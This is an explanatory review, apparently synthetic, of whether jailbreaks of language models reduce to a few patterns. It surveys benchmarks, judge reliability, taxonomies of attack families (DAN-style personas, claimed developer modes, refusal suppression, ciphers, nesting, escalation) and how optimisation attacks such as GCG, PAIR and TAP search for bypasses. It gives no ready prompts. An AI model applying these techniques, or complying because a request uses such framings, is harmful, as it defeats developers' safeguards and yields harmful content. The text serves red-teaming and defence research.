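# Do jailbreaks of language models reduce to a few simple attack patterns?

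## What would it mean for jailbreaks to reduce to a few simple patterns?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks are a single sentence that anyone could type. Others come from an automated search and look like random characters. Many published jailbreaks closely resemble each other, which raises the question of whether most jailbreaks are variations on a few simple patterns.

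If a few patterns cover nearly all jailbreaks, a developer can train a model against each one and expect to stop most attacks. The same training would stop far fewer if the known patterns are only the ones that people happened to find and write down.

### Safety training, refusals and jailbreaks

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing, which includes accounts of fraud, malware and poisons. Developers then apply safety training, in which people or other models compare candidate answers to harmful requests, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make refusals more likely. According to *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), such training often gives a model a "refusal mechanism", meaning that it identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out. The refusal may be a single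 sentence, or a warning and an offer of safer help. Many products also have a safeguard classifier, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones, so an attack on a product may have to get past both the classifier and the model's own training.

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, put the attacker's task in a formula. Given a model, a harmful goal G and a judge, meaning the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as a success, the task is to find a text P such that

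JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True.

The formula doesn't limit what P looks like or how anyone finds it, so the word "jailbreak" covers both a white lie and a string of gibberish. The formula also makes every claim about jailbreaks depend on the judge.

Prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two terms, as Willison (2024) complained. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by whose intent the attack defeats. In a jailbreak the user works against the intent of the model's designer, while in a prompt injection a third party works against the user, for instance by planting an instruction in a web page or email that the user's assistant will read.

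### From a false claim to gradient search

An attack pattern is one reusable way of changing or framing a request, such as a role for the model to play, a claim of permission, or an encoding. The simplest attacks use only one pattern, as when a user asks for something harmful and lies about who they are or why they need it.

A template attack uses a fixed text with a gap where any harmful request can go. The text may set up a story, present the request as a programming exercise or put it into a cipher. A template that works on nearly any harmful request in a domain is a universal jailbreak.

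A best-of-N attack uses a short program to make random changes to a request and send each variant until one works. In an LLM-driven attack, a second language model drafts a prompt, receives the target's answer, and revises the prompt. PAIR, a much-tested attack from 2023, works this way. In an optimisation-based attack, an algorithm repeatedly changes a text and keeps the changes that raise a score. The best-known of these attacks, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), uses the model's weights to compute which changes to a string of characters would make a compliant answer more likely.

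These kinds overlap. Nasr and colleagues describe gradient methods, reinforcement learning, random search and human attackers as versions of one loop, in which a person or program proposes prompts, looks at the results and tries again. A hand-written template often comes from such a loop too. Its author may have spent days on trial and error before posting it, and others can then copy it without repeating that work.

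### What "simple" can mean

People who call an attack simple may mean that it takes little skill, needs few queries to the model, works without access to the weights, uses readable text, or needs no adapting to the target. An attack can be simple in one of these ways and far from simple in another.

| Kind of attack | Skill needed to use it | Queries to the target | Access | Readable text | Adapted to the target |
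|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | None | One or a few | Answers only | Yes | No |
| Template | None to copy, some to write | One per template | Answers only | Usually, except for ciphers | No |
| Best-of-N | A short program | Dozens or more | Answers only | Partly garbled | No |
| LLM-driven | Running existing software | A few to a hundred or so | Answers only | Usually | Yes |
| Gradient search | Technical skill and hardware | Hundreds of thousands | Weights and gradients | No | Yes, to the model used in the search |

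Researchers call an attack black-box if it needs only the model's answers and white-box if it needs the weights. GCG is white-box and takes a lot of computation. Nasr and colleagues cite 500 rounds of 512 queries each, or 256,000 in all, to produce a suffix of 20 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). But the suffix is text that anyone can paste in, and optimised suffixes sometimes work on models other than the one used to produce them. When they do, using one takes no more skill than using a template.

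Even the number of queries is ambiguous, because some attacks call a helper model as well as the target. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts calls to the target separately from calls to the attacker's own helper. With a limit of 100 target calls per request, an LLM-driven attack called ReNeLLM used 3.9 of them on average, and Best-of-N used 42.5. But ReNeLLM may call its helper many times before it sends anything to the target, whereas Best-of-N has no helper. Which of the two is simpler depends on the attacker. Someone who fears losing an account after too many suspicious messages will want few target calls, while someone with no computing power of their own will want no helper.

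Adaptation is the sense that matters most for judging defences. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence it faces. Real attackers change their prompts, so a defence that blocks every prompt on a fixed list may still fail against them.

### How researchers measure success

Comparing attacks requires a common set of harmful requests, and much of the literature uses one of two sets from 2024. HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images. Mazeika and colleagues used it to test 18 attack methods against 33 models. JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 harmful behaviours and 100 harmless ones on matching topics to detect models and defences that refuse too much. Chao and colleagues, who created JailbreakBench, also published the attack prompts and a leaderboard that lists each attack's level of access to the model and the number of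 queries it used.

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains an answer that the judge calls harmful. In an invented example, an attacker tries one template once on each of ten requests, and the judge marks three of the answers as harmful, so the ASR is 30%. The attacker then makes five attempts per request, and the judge marks 15 of the 50 answers as harmful, spread across six requests. A request usually counts as a success if any attempt on it succeeds, so the ASR is now 60%. The template is no better than before, because each answer still has a 30% chance of being harmful.

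The number of attempts allowed is the query budget, and its effect is easy to work out in the simplest case. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of an attack that works 1% of the time. It has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts.

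So any elaborate attack should be compared with simply repeating the plain request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, 50 times each with the randomness of its output set high. The ASR was 83%. An earlier study of the same model reported 31% for a single plain attempt and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, with most of the others below 60%. The studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough. A bigger problem is that, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, many of the 160 requests are not really harmful (one asks for tips on using adult dating apps), so answering them is not a safety failure. The experiment makes a strong case for including repeated plain requests as a baseline, but it is weaker evidence that repetition alone overcomes Llama 2's safety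 training.

An attack's measured success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 96.0%, the highest of eight attacks, when the judge only checked that answers contained no stock refusal phrases. The rate fell to 2.7%, the lowest of the eight, when a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

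One difficulty is that there is no standard definition of a successful jailbreak. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) lists three in current use: the model does not explicitly refuse, it makes a real attempt at an answer, or the answer fulfils the harmful purpose. Many answers fall between these, such as one that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it. HarmBench uses the second definition, so it counts a clear attempt as a success even if the resulting computer code is wrong. A model may also do worse work under a jailbreak than it normally would, a loss known as the jailbreak tax.

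Judges also make mistakes by their own standards. Chao and colleagues compared judges with human labels on 300 examples and found that phrase matching agreed with the humans 56.0% of the time and the best model judge 90.7%. Errors are more common on harder material. The judge that Maple and colleagues used in October 2026 missed 16.4% of harmful answers in its calibration set and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If those rates held everywhere, the benchmark's ASR would be about 37.9% even for a model that never gave a harmful answer. The overall ASR under attack was 18.65%, so the judge must err less often on the benchmark as a whole than on the calibration answers, and nobody can use the published error rates to correct the scores.

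The judge called the same eight models' answers unsafe for 11.08% of the requests in their plain form. The attacks raised that rate by about 7.6 percentage points, to 18.65%. For three of the models, the judge called answers unsafe more often on the plain requests than on the attacks.

### Three separate claims

"Jailbreaks reduce to a few simple patterns" can stand for at least three claims.

- The descriptive claim: most known attacks are made from a small number of patterns.
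- The comparative claim: simple attacks succeed as often as optimised ones.
- The causal claim: all of these attacks exploit the same weakness in the model.

None of these claims implies the others. If every jailbreak on record used either a role or a claim of permission, the descriptive claim would be true. But gradient search might still beat both patterns on every model, and the two patterns might work for unrelated reasons.

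Evidence for the descriptive claim has to come from sorting a large collection of attacks, and the number of patterns depends on how finely one sorts. Maple and colleagues sort attacks into four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms, assigning each attack to its single dominant mechanism, so whether their scheme supports "a few" depends on which level one counts. A scheme is more credible if its rules were fixed before anyone counted, and more credible still if attacks invented later fit into it without new classes. Collections hold what people chose to publish, and people copy each other, so a short list of patterns could reflect attackers' habits more than the limits of what works.

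Testing the comparative claim requires giving both kinds of attack the same requests, models, judge and budget. HarmBench and JailbreakBench supply common requests and judges, but as He and colleagues observe, this does not equalise the resources each attack uses. That difference can decide which attack does better. On one small model, Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack which rewords the request led a storytelling template by 64% to 32%. When they gave the template five attempts instead of one and cut the rewording attack from five parallel searches to one, the template led by 66% to 16%. With only 50 requests and no repeat runs, the exact figures mean little, but a reversal that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

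Settings within a single attack cause a similar problem. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that PAIR reached 69% on one model with the best of three sets of instructions for its attacker model, and 88% when success with any of the three sets counted. Researchers who run a rival attack in one configuration and their own in several will therefore tend to find that their own does better. There is also little reason to expect attacks to rank the same on every model. In the HarmBench experiments, every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and all the models were weak against some attack.

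Success rates are not enough to support the causal claim, because two attacks can succeed or fail equally often for different reasons. Maple and colleagues measured unsafe-answer rates of 35.7% for role-play and templates and 32.8% for attacks that ask for the answer inside a set structure. The rates for encodings, direct attempts to override the model's instructions, and small alterations of the text ranged from 12.0% to 14.9%. The low rate for encodings might mean that safety training covers them, but it might equally mean that some of the models could not decode the request. In the second case, a more capable model with the same safety training would be easier to break with encodings.

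Intervening on a model gives better evidence. If all attacks exploit one weakness, training a model to resist one attack should protect it against the rest. Mazeika and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training a seven-billion-parameter model to refuse while continually attacking it with GCG. The model became more robust to every attack they tested, which suggests that the attacks have something in common. The gain was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, which a single shared weakness does not easily explain. Researchers can also check whether different attacks disturb the same signals inside the model.

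## How many distinct patterns do published jailbreaks use?

Researchers have sorted published jailbreaks into as few as five categories and as many as 5,688. They often studied similar attacks, so most of the difference comes from how they sorted them.

### Seven common families

Seven families of attack recur across these schemes under different names. In the most familiar one, the user gives the model a role or sets the request in a story. The best-known role is DAN, short for "do anything now", a character who supposedly has no rules. When the request is set in a story, a character needs the harmful information, and the model writes it as part of the plot.

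A user can also claim authority or permission, for example by saying that the model is in a developer's test mode, that the conversation is an approved exception, or that a government body is running a safety drill. Fake academic citations work similarly, by making the request look respectable.

In refusal suppression, the user leaves the request unchanged but adds instructions meant to prevent a refusal. The user forbids apologies and warnings, dictates the first words of the answer, or invents a penalty for declining. Some versions of DAN include a game in which the character loses points every time it refuses.

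In encoding and translation, the user writes the request in a cipher, with deliberate misspellings or in a language with little training data, hoping that the model can still read it but won't treat it as harmful. In nesting, the user makes the request part of another task, such as completing a program, translating a passage or filling in a table.

The last two families depend on what comes before the request. In gradual escalation, the user starts with something harmless and goes a little further in each message. Crescendo, an attack from 2024, is the standard example. In the other family, the user fills the prompt with sample exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, so that the model continues in the same way.

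The seven families overlap a good deal. A prompt that casts the model as a character with no rules both assigns a role and claims permission, and a DAN prompt with a points game adds refusal suppression. The families cover only jailbreaks that people can read, so they exclude the strings that GCG produces, which have no framing a reader could name.

### Prompts that people share and type

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord, prompt websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly from the tags users had given them. To group the jailbreaks, they scored the similarity of each pair by how many single-character edits would turn one text into the other. They then linked pairs with a similarity above 0.5 and ran an algorithm that finds tightly linked groups.

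The researchers sorted the prompts into 131 groups, which they call communities. Three other grouping algorithms produced between 127 and 140, so the choice of algorithm made little difference to the number. About 91% of the communities contain fewer than nine prompts. The researchers read the prompts in the 11 larger communities and named each one. For example, prompts in "Opposite" ask for one character who gives the normal answer and another who contradicts it, and prompts in "Exception" claim that the usual ethical rules don't apply to the conversation.

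This method groups prompts by their wording, so a community is mostly a set of edited copies. DAN is among the ten most distinctive keywords of four of the 11 large communities, and "betterdan" appears in a fifth. Sorting by idea would probably merge some of these. One community can also contain several ideas. Prompts in the "Advanced" community tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions, claim that a developer mode is on, suggest that the model's knowledge is out of date, and demand an answer even if the model has to make one up. So 131 is a fair count of copied texts but a poor measure of the number of patterns.

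Blocking copies of a known prompt also takes a different defence from blocking the pattern behind it. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested had a success rate below 10%. Changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts then raised their success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. The update seems to have made the model much better at resisting specific wordings than at resisting the patterns behind them.

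Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, tried to count the distinct tactics used in jailbreaks. They took single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged in two public logs of real chatbot use, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. They kept only the prompts that drew a harmful answer from a small model with light safety training, which left about 16,850. They read about 200 of these and identified 35 tactics. GPT-4 then labelled the tactics in the whole set, defining new ones as it went, and found 105,438 uses, or about six per prompt. The researchers grouped definitions with similar meanings, which left 5,688 clusters.

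So one team got counts of both 35 and 5,688 from the same set of prompts. Even the shorter list counts similar patterns separately, with different entries for putting a request into a conversation, a play script, a JSON file and a CSV file. At least four entries involve giving the model a role or personality, and one is just asking politely. Most of the list would fit into the seven families. The main exception is padding with irrelevant details.

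The longer count is probably inflated because GPT-4 described the same trick in different words and the clustering kept the descriptions apart. LMSYS-Chat-1M alone gave 2,526 clusters and WildChat alone gave 3,903. If those clusters stayed the same when the researchers pooled the logs, the two have only about 740 in common. People may really have thousands of different ideas, most of which turn up in only one of two large logs, but that seems less likely. The most common themes across all the tactics were familiar ones, including role play, coded language, fictional characters and the denial of ethical constraints. But the 20 largest clusters account for only a small fraction of the uses, so no short list of very specific tactics would cover the data.

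Both collections also miss whole families of jailbreaks because of how they were gathered. Jiang and colleagues used only single-turn conversations, and Shen and colleagues gathered texts that people could copy and paste, so neither could have found much gradual escalation over several turns, however common it was.

### Attacks built from parts

If a typical jailbreak uses six tactics, it may be more useful to count the tactics than the finished attacks. Jiang and colleagues tested this by giving a language model random selections of tactics and telling it to rewrite plain harmful requests with them. Against GPT-4, their method succeeded on about as many requests as PAIR (79.9% versus 78.6%), but it found more varied successful prompts. When they looked for up to five clearly different successful prompts per request within 30 attempts, the success rate, averaged over one to five prompts,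 was 60.1% for their method and 44.9% for PAIR.

In 2024, Doumbouya and colleagues introduced h4rm3l, a small programming language for jailbreaks that makes the parts of an attack explicit. *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an h4rm3l attack as a chain of text transformations, with a program assembling new chains automatically. Users can add their own transformations, so the language has no final count of patterns.

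*Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions* (Huang, 2024) uses a fixed set of 20 reversible changes to text, some taken from earlier attacks and others invented for the paper. Because the changes are reversible, a program can encode the request and decode the answer. They include ciphers, Morse code, reversed words and repeated vowels, and nearly all would count as encoding in the scheme of seven families.

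Even a set this small allows a great many attacks. Someone who uses up to three of the 20 at a time, ignoring their order, can choose from

20 + (20 × 19)/2 + (20 × 19 × 18)/6 = 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,350

combinations. Order matters for text transformations, since reversing a text and then enciphering it can give a different result from doing so the other way round. Counting each order separately raises the total to 7,240, although some orders make no sense and Huang excluded them. The same sum for seven families, ignoring order, gives 63. Every one of those combinations also has endless possible wordings.

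Huang tested random compositions on five models from 2024. A single composition rarely worked. With 25 compositions per request, the success rate ranged from 83.8% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 91.2% on Claude 3 Opus.

Huang thought the transformations exploit many different weaknesses, because on every model the 20 single transformations together broke far more requests than the best one alone. But several attempts usually succeed more often than one, even if they all exploit the same weakness. If each composition had an independent 8% chance of success, at least one of 25 would succeed about 88% of the time, which is within the range that Huang measured. A better test would compare 25 different transformations with 25 variants of a single transformation. Without that test, we can't rule out that all 1,350 combinations exploit the same weakness. If they do, a model that learned to treat any encoded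 request as suspicious might resist nearly all of them.

### What expert red-teamers send

Collections from forums and chat logs mostly show what ordinary users try. For *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 28 jailbreaks at Anthropic, mostly from specialists, to measure how much ability models lose under attack. Fifteen came from outside experts in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding flaws, and five came from red-teaming organisations, which test systems by attacking them. Most of the rest came from academic papers.

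Ciphers account for 19 of the 28. The ciphers range from simple letter substitution to schemes that hide the request in chess moves, number sequences or the comments of a computer program. The researchers label each attack with one or more of six mechanisms: encoding, persona, prompt injection, disguised output, many examples, and optimised prefixes or suffixes. (Here "prompt injection" mostly means text that imitates the system's own messages or instructions, although the user is the one writing it.)

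By these labels, 17 of the 28 attacks combine two or three mechanisms. Fourteen of the experts' 20 attacks do so, compared with two of the six from academic papers. Seven attacks use a persona, always with another mechanism, whereas the forum prompts from 2023 often consisted mostly of a persona.

The defences probably explain much of this shift. Many of the expert attacks targeted Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons, which include classifiers. A cipher might hide a dangerous word from a classifier, but giving the model a role does not. Eight of the attacks also make the model disguise its answer, which would be pointless if nothing were checking the output.

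The proportions don't show how often experts use each pattern, because Zhu and colleagues chose the attacks to cover a broad range. All 28 are templates, so the set excludes LLM-driven attacks and any escalation that responds to the model's answers. Most of the 28 also fail against the classifiers that Anthropic now uses. Still, the set shows how quickly a list of common patterns can go out of date. A developer who had trained mainly against the popular prompts of 2023 would have prepared for personas, but most of the attacks in this set use ciphers.

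### Attacks that look new

The strongest evidence on recombination comes from a late 2026 study in which Ma and colleagues turned each of 47 published attacks into a program and had a coding agent rewrite the programs after seeing how target models responded. The agent could revise one attack, combine two, or propose a new one. The team kept 65 of the 72 resulting attacks.

Revision alone raised the average success rate of the 47 attacks from 18.8% to 47.3% on the four models used in development, and 44 of the attacks improved. One attack that replaced words with emoji had succeeded only 0.5% of the time. The agent kept the emoji, turned them into a puzzle with a key, and made solving the puzzle part of a story, which raised the success rate to 60.5%. The revised attack combined two of the seven families, encoding and fiction.

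On average, the 15 combinations beat the stronger of their two parent attacks by 10.7 percentage points, and 13 of the 15 improved on it. Some of that gain may come from extra tuning, because the agent refined each combination over several rounds. A fairer comparison would have given the parent attacks the same extra refinement.

A developer who ranks attack patterns by how well they work alone, and ignores the weak ones, could miss parts of the next strong attack. One discarded combination joined the emoji puzzle to a fake earlier reply from the model. Its success rate was only 36.5%, well below that of the stronger of the two attacks it combined. The agent later reused the puzzle in an attack that succeeded on all 50 requests against all four development models. Across all the attacks, Ma and colleagues found that the most frequently reused parts did not consistently belong to the most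 successful attacks.

The ten attacks that the agent proposed without using a parent are the best test of whether new structures still appear. They averaged 83.2% on the development models. They look unlike most earlier jailbreaks. In one, the model restores a damaged document, and in another it works backwards from an incident to its causes. According to Ma and colleagues, each attack changes the intermediate problem that the model has to solve, and the harmful content comes out as part of the solution. The attacks therefore still use nesting in another task, often with some encoding or fiction added.

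This gives limited support to the idea that new attacks reuse old patterns. The agent could see the existing attacks when it made its proposals, so some resemblance was likely. Nesting is also a very broad category. Almost any document could contain harmful instructions, so almost any unfamiliar writing task would count as nesting. A developer who had trained a model on code completion and translation would have trained it on forms of nesting, but might still have been unprepared for the damaged document.

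The improved attacks also worked on requests and models that the agent had not used to develop them. On 50 new requests and seven models, three of them new, a selection of the best improved attacks averaged a 76.3% success rate, compared with 38.5% for the best of the originals. In a separate test, coding agents could choose from the whole library and adapt the attacks, with at most ten calls to the target per request. They succeeded on 100% of requests against GPT-5.6 Sol, 92% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% against Gemini 3.8 Flash. On average they found 2.6 different attacks that worked for each request, so blocking one would often have left another that worked.

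Published attacks were useful even without the evolved ones. In a small test of 20 requests against Gemini 3.8 Flash, one agent succeeded on 25% with no attack library, 50% with a library of only published attacks, and 75% when the library also included evolved attacks.

### What a category tells a developer

In order of size, the counts are:

| Source | Material | Basis for the categories | Number |
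|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 28 attacks, mostly from experts | One or more mechanism labels per attack | 6 |
| Ma and colleagues | 47 published attacks | One category per attack | 10 |
| Huang | Encodings, old and new | Reversible changes to a text | 20 |
| Jiang and colleagues | About 200 prompts from chat logs | Reading by hand | 35 |
| Shen and colleagues | 1,405 shared prompts | Similar wording | 131 |
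| Ma and colleagues | 65 evolved attacks | Separate parts of each attack | 364 |
| Jiang and colleagues | About 16,850 prompts from chat logs | Similar definitions written by GPT-4 | 5,688 |

The finest classifications don't simplify anything. Ma and colleagues found 364 parts in 65 attacks, so a developer would have more parts to learn than attacks. The 5,688 clusters from the chat logs amount to one for every three prompts. Wei and colleagues listed only two categories in 2023, but these are ways safety training fails rather than patterns of attack.

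A problem with coarse schemes is that they can mix ways of framing a request with ways of finding a prompt. Most of the ten categories that Ma and colleagues use are framings, but the largest, with nine attacks, is automated search, and the prompt a search finds could use a role, a cipher or anything else.

In *Paper2Skill*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn 30 jailbreak papers into reusable attack descriptions, which they sorted into five categories. Three of these (context manipulation, prompt injection and role confusion) contain 28 of the 30 descriptions. Their success rates were almost the same, at 44.7%, 47.3% and 45.0%, so knowing which of the three an attack belonged to would barely have helped predict whether it would work. The target model mattered far more, with success rates of 90.6% on DeepSeek V4 Pro, 31.3% on GPT-5.5 and 11.4% on Claude Opus 4.8.

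Rebuilding the attacks may have hidden some real differences, because a single coding agent wrote the prompts for all 30 and could have made them more alike. When Wu and colleagues reproduced six of the attacks under settings closer to those in the original papers, the success rates ranged from 34 points below the published ones to 37.5 points above. Categories can also separate attacks by success rate better than they did here, since the rates Maple and colleagues measured differed widely between categories.

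*Paper2Skill* assigns each of the 30 papers to one category, which can hide recombination. Judging by their titles, at least four of the papers, including the one on h4rm3l, are about composing attacks from parts, but each counts as a single attack. *Paper2Skill* contains no experiment on recombination.

This evidence supports a weak form of the descriptive claim. About seven to ten broad families can describe most published human-readable jailbreaks, including many that look new. But the families are so broad that almost any attack would fit one, and a developer who knows only an attack's family can't predict its wording, what it will be combined with, or whether it will work.

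An attacker may not need a new jailbreak. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) tested how well a non-expert could do by choosing among 70 known ones. They used bandit algorithms, which learn by trial and error which option works most often. The algorithms trained on about 9,000 harmful requests, then chose jailbreaks for 1,239 others on 15 models with downloadable weights.

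Only 16 of the 70 jailbreaks had an average success rate of 60% or more across the 15 models, and the best choice depended on the model. One jailbreak that averaged about 73% overall succeeded only 6% of the time on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, where the best algorithm for choosing jailbreaks reached 49% by using others. With five jailbreaks per request, the average success rate across the models was as high as 97%.

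These figures should be compared with a baseline of about 44%, the share of requests the models answered with no jailbreak. When the researchers kept only the ten weakest jailbreaks, several of the algorithms still reached 50%, not much above that baseline. Picking at random among those ten gave about 20%, so a badly chosen jailbreak was worse than none. Commercial systems may also be harder to break this way. In a small trial, Shukla and colleagues used choices learned on a Llama model to attack xAI's Grok and succeeded 21% of the time.

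## How do optimisation-based attacks work, and what do they find?

Shukla and colleagues automated the choice among jailbreaks that people had already written. In an optimisation-based attack, an algorithm also writes the text, which doesn't have to mean anything to a human reader. If these searches find attacks unlike any that people have thought of, a list of human attack patterns is incomplete, even if it describes the published prompts well.

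### What GCG minimises

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG, the starting point for most later work of this kind. The attacker leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a string of tokens, the suffix, after it. The algorithm searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. Formally, it looks for the suffix x with the smallest

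loss(x) = −log p(t | q, x).

Here q is the request and t is the agreeing opening that the attacker wants, usually a short phrase that repeats the request. The term p(t | q, x) is the probability that the model begins its answer with exactly t after reading q followed by x. A language model produces one token at a time, so if t consists of the tokens t₁ to tₘ, the loss is a sum with one term per token:

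loss(x) = −[log p(t₁ | q, x) + log p(t₂ | q, x, t₁) + … + log p(tₘ | q, x, t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)].

Suppose t has three tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The whole opening then has a probability of 0.125, and the loss is about 2.08. A suffix that raises each probability to 0.9 cuts the loss to about 0.32.

The loss covers only the opening of the response because a model that has started to agree usually goes on to answer. If the loss covered a complete harmful answer, the attacker would have to write that answer in advance, and the loss would penalise different answers that were just as harmful. A single agreeable word is too short a target because, as Zou and colleagues point out, a suffix could produce it by changing the subject and asking for a joke.

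GCG's goal of making the model open with agreement came from hand-written jailbreaks that use refusal suppression. When Zou and colleagues asked GPT-4 to begin that way, the success rate rose from 8.0% to 13.1%. The GCG algorithm produced text that achieved this goal far more often.

### The cost of the search

An attacker can change every pixel of an image very slightly in the direction the gradient indicates to attack an image classifier. Text can't be changed slightly in this way, because each token comes from a fixed list. Llama 2's list has about 32,000 tokens, which allows 32,000²⁰, or roughly 10⁹⁰, different suffixes of 20 tokens. Even changing only one token at a time leaves 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possible swaps at each step.

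GCG uses the gradient to estimate how much each swap would lower the loss. The estimate is only reliable for small changes, and replacing a token is a large one, so GCG uses it only to shortlist 256 tokens for each of the 20 positions, which leaves 5,120 swaps. It picks 512 of these at random, runs the model on each, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Over the 500 steps of the original setting, this adds up to the 256,000 evaluations that Nasr and colleagues cite. Testing every possible swap at each step would have taken 320 million. The attacker runs the evaluations on their own copy of an open model, so no company sees them.

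A universal suffix takes more computation to find, because each candidate has to be tested on many requests. Zou and colleagues used 25 requests, so the upper limit is 25 × 256,000 = 6.4 million evaluations per model. The true figure is lower, since the algorithm adds the requests one by one. The attacker only has to run this search once. On 100 requests not used in the search, the resulting suffixes succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna 7B, a lightly safety-trained open model, and 84% of the time on Llama 2 7B.

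An earlier method, AutoPrompt, reached only 35% on the same Llama 2 test with the same number of candidates per step. Both methods use gradients to shortlist tokens, but AutoPrompt chooses one position before each step, while GCG compares swaps at all positions. Zou and colleagues acknowledged that every main element of their attack had already existed in a very similar form, and credited the result to how they combined those elements.

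They also tried the suffixes on closed models, testing each request with three suffixes found on open models and a fourth made by joining those three. At least one worked for 86.6% of requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. Longer searches eventually made the suffixes less effective on other models, because the algorithm was fitting them too closely to the models used in the search.

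Nearly all the prompts that still failed on GPT-3.5 succeeded after one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording the readable part of each.

### Searching with a second language model

LLM-driven attacks search for prompts written in ordinary language. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduces PAIR, in which an attacker model revises its prompt using the target's answer and a judge's score.

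PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) runs 30 separate conversations with the attacker model and allows up to three attempts in each. It therefore sends at most 90 queries per request, about one for every 2,800 evaluations in GCG. Because each conversation allows only two revisions, PAIR relies more on fresh starts than on refinement. The fresh starts aren't very varied. PAIR instructs the attacker model to use logical argument, endorsement by an authority or role play, so the search begins with framings that people already used.

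PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests against Vicuna 13B and 48% against GPT-4, but only 4% against Llama 2 7B and none against Claude 2. A likely reason for the low rates is that refusals give PAIR little information. If the target refuses every attempt in much the same way, its responses don't show which prompt came closest. GCG can still compare prompts, because the loss changes a little with each swap even while the model is refusing. Even with this advantage, GCG reached only 2% on Llama 2 in the same experiments.

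*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR into an attack called TAP (tree of attacks with pruning). At each step, the attacker model writes several versions of a prompt. Before any are sent to the target, an evaluator model discards those that look unlikely to work. The attack then sends the rest to the target and keeps the prompts with the highest-scoring answers for the next step.

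Against GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 37.7 queries for the best earlier method. Mehrotra and colleagues then removed each of TAP's additions in turn, using GPT-4 Turbo as the target. With only one new version per step, success fell from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, success stayed within 12 points of the full attack but took nearly twice as many queries. So writing several versions accounts for most of the added success, and pruning mainly saves queries to the target. The query count overstates this saving because it leaves out the evaluator call that each pruning decision requires.

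TAP needed only a few more lines of code than PAIR. Like GCG, it produced a large gain by slightly rearranging an existing method.

### A hand-written template with a search attached

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) combines a simple attack with an optimised one by adding a 25-token suffix to a handwritten template. A random search changed a few tokens of the suffix at a time and kept a change if it made the model more likely to begin its reply with a word of agreement. The search needs no gradients, only the probabilities that the model assigns to its next token, which OpenAI's service made partly available at the time. A run could take up to 10,000 steps.

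The researchers used the same signal when they wrote the template by hand. They optimised its rules one at a time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, looking for those that made the agreeing first word more probable, roughly as the search later did with the suffix.

For hard requests, the search often started from a suffix that had worked on an easier request. The table shows how much each step added. All the models date from before 2025. An answer counted as a success only if GPT-4 gave it the top score of ten.

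| Target | Template alone | With random search | With search starting from an earlier suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | not needed | not needed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | – | 96% |
| GPT-4o, rewritten template | 72% | – | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| R2D2, standard template | 8% | – | 12% |
| R2D2, template with a sample answer | 90% | 100% | – |

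The template and the search mattered to very different degrees on different models. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed only the template. On both Llama models, the template achieved nothing until the researchers added the search. On GPT-4o, the standard template failed completely and the search hardly helped, but a template rewritten by hand for that model succeeded 72% of the time without any search. Testing only templates would have made Llama 3 8B look perfectly safe, and testing only the standard template with a search would have made GPT-4o look almost as safe.

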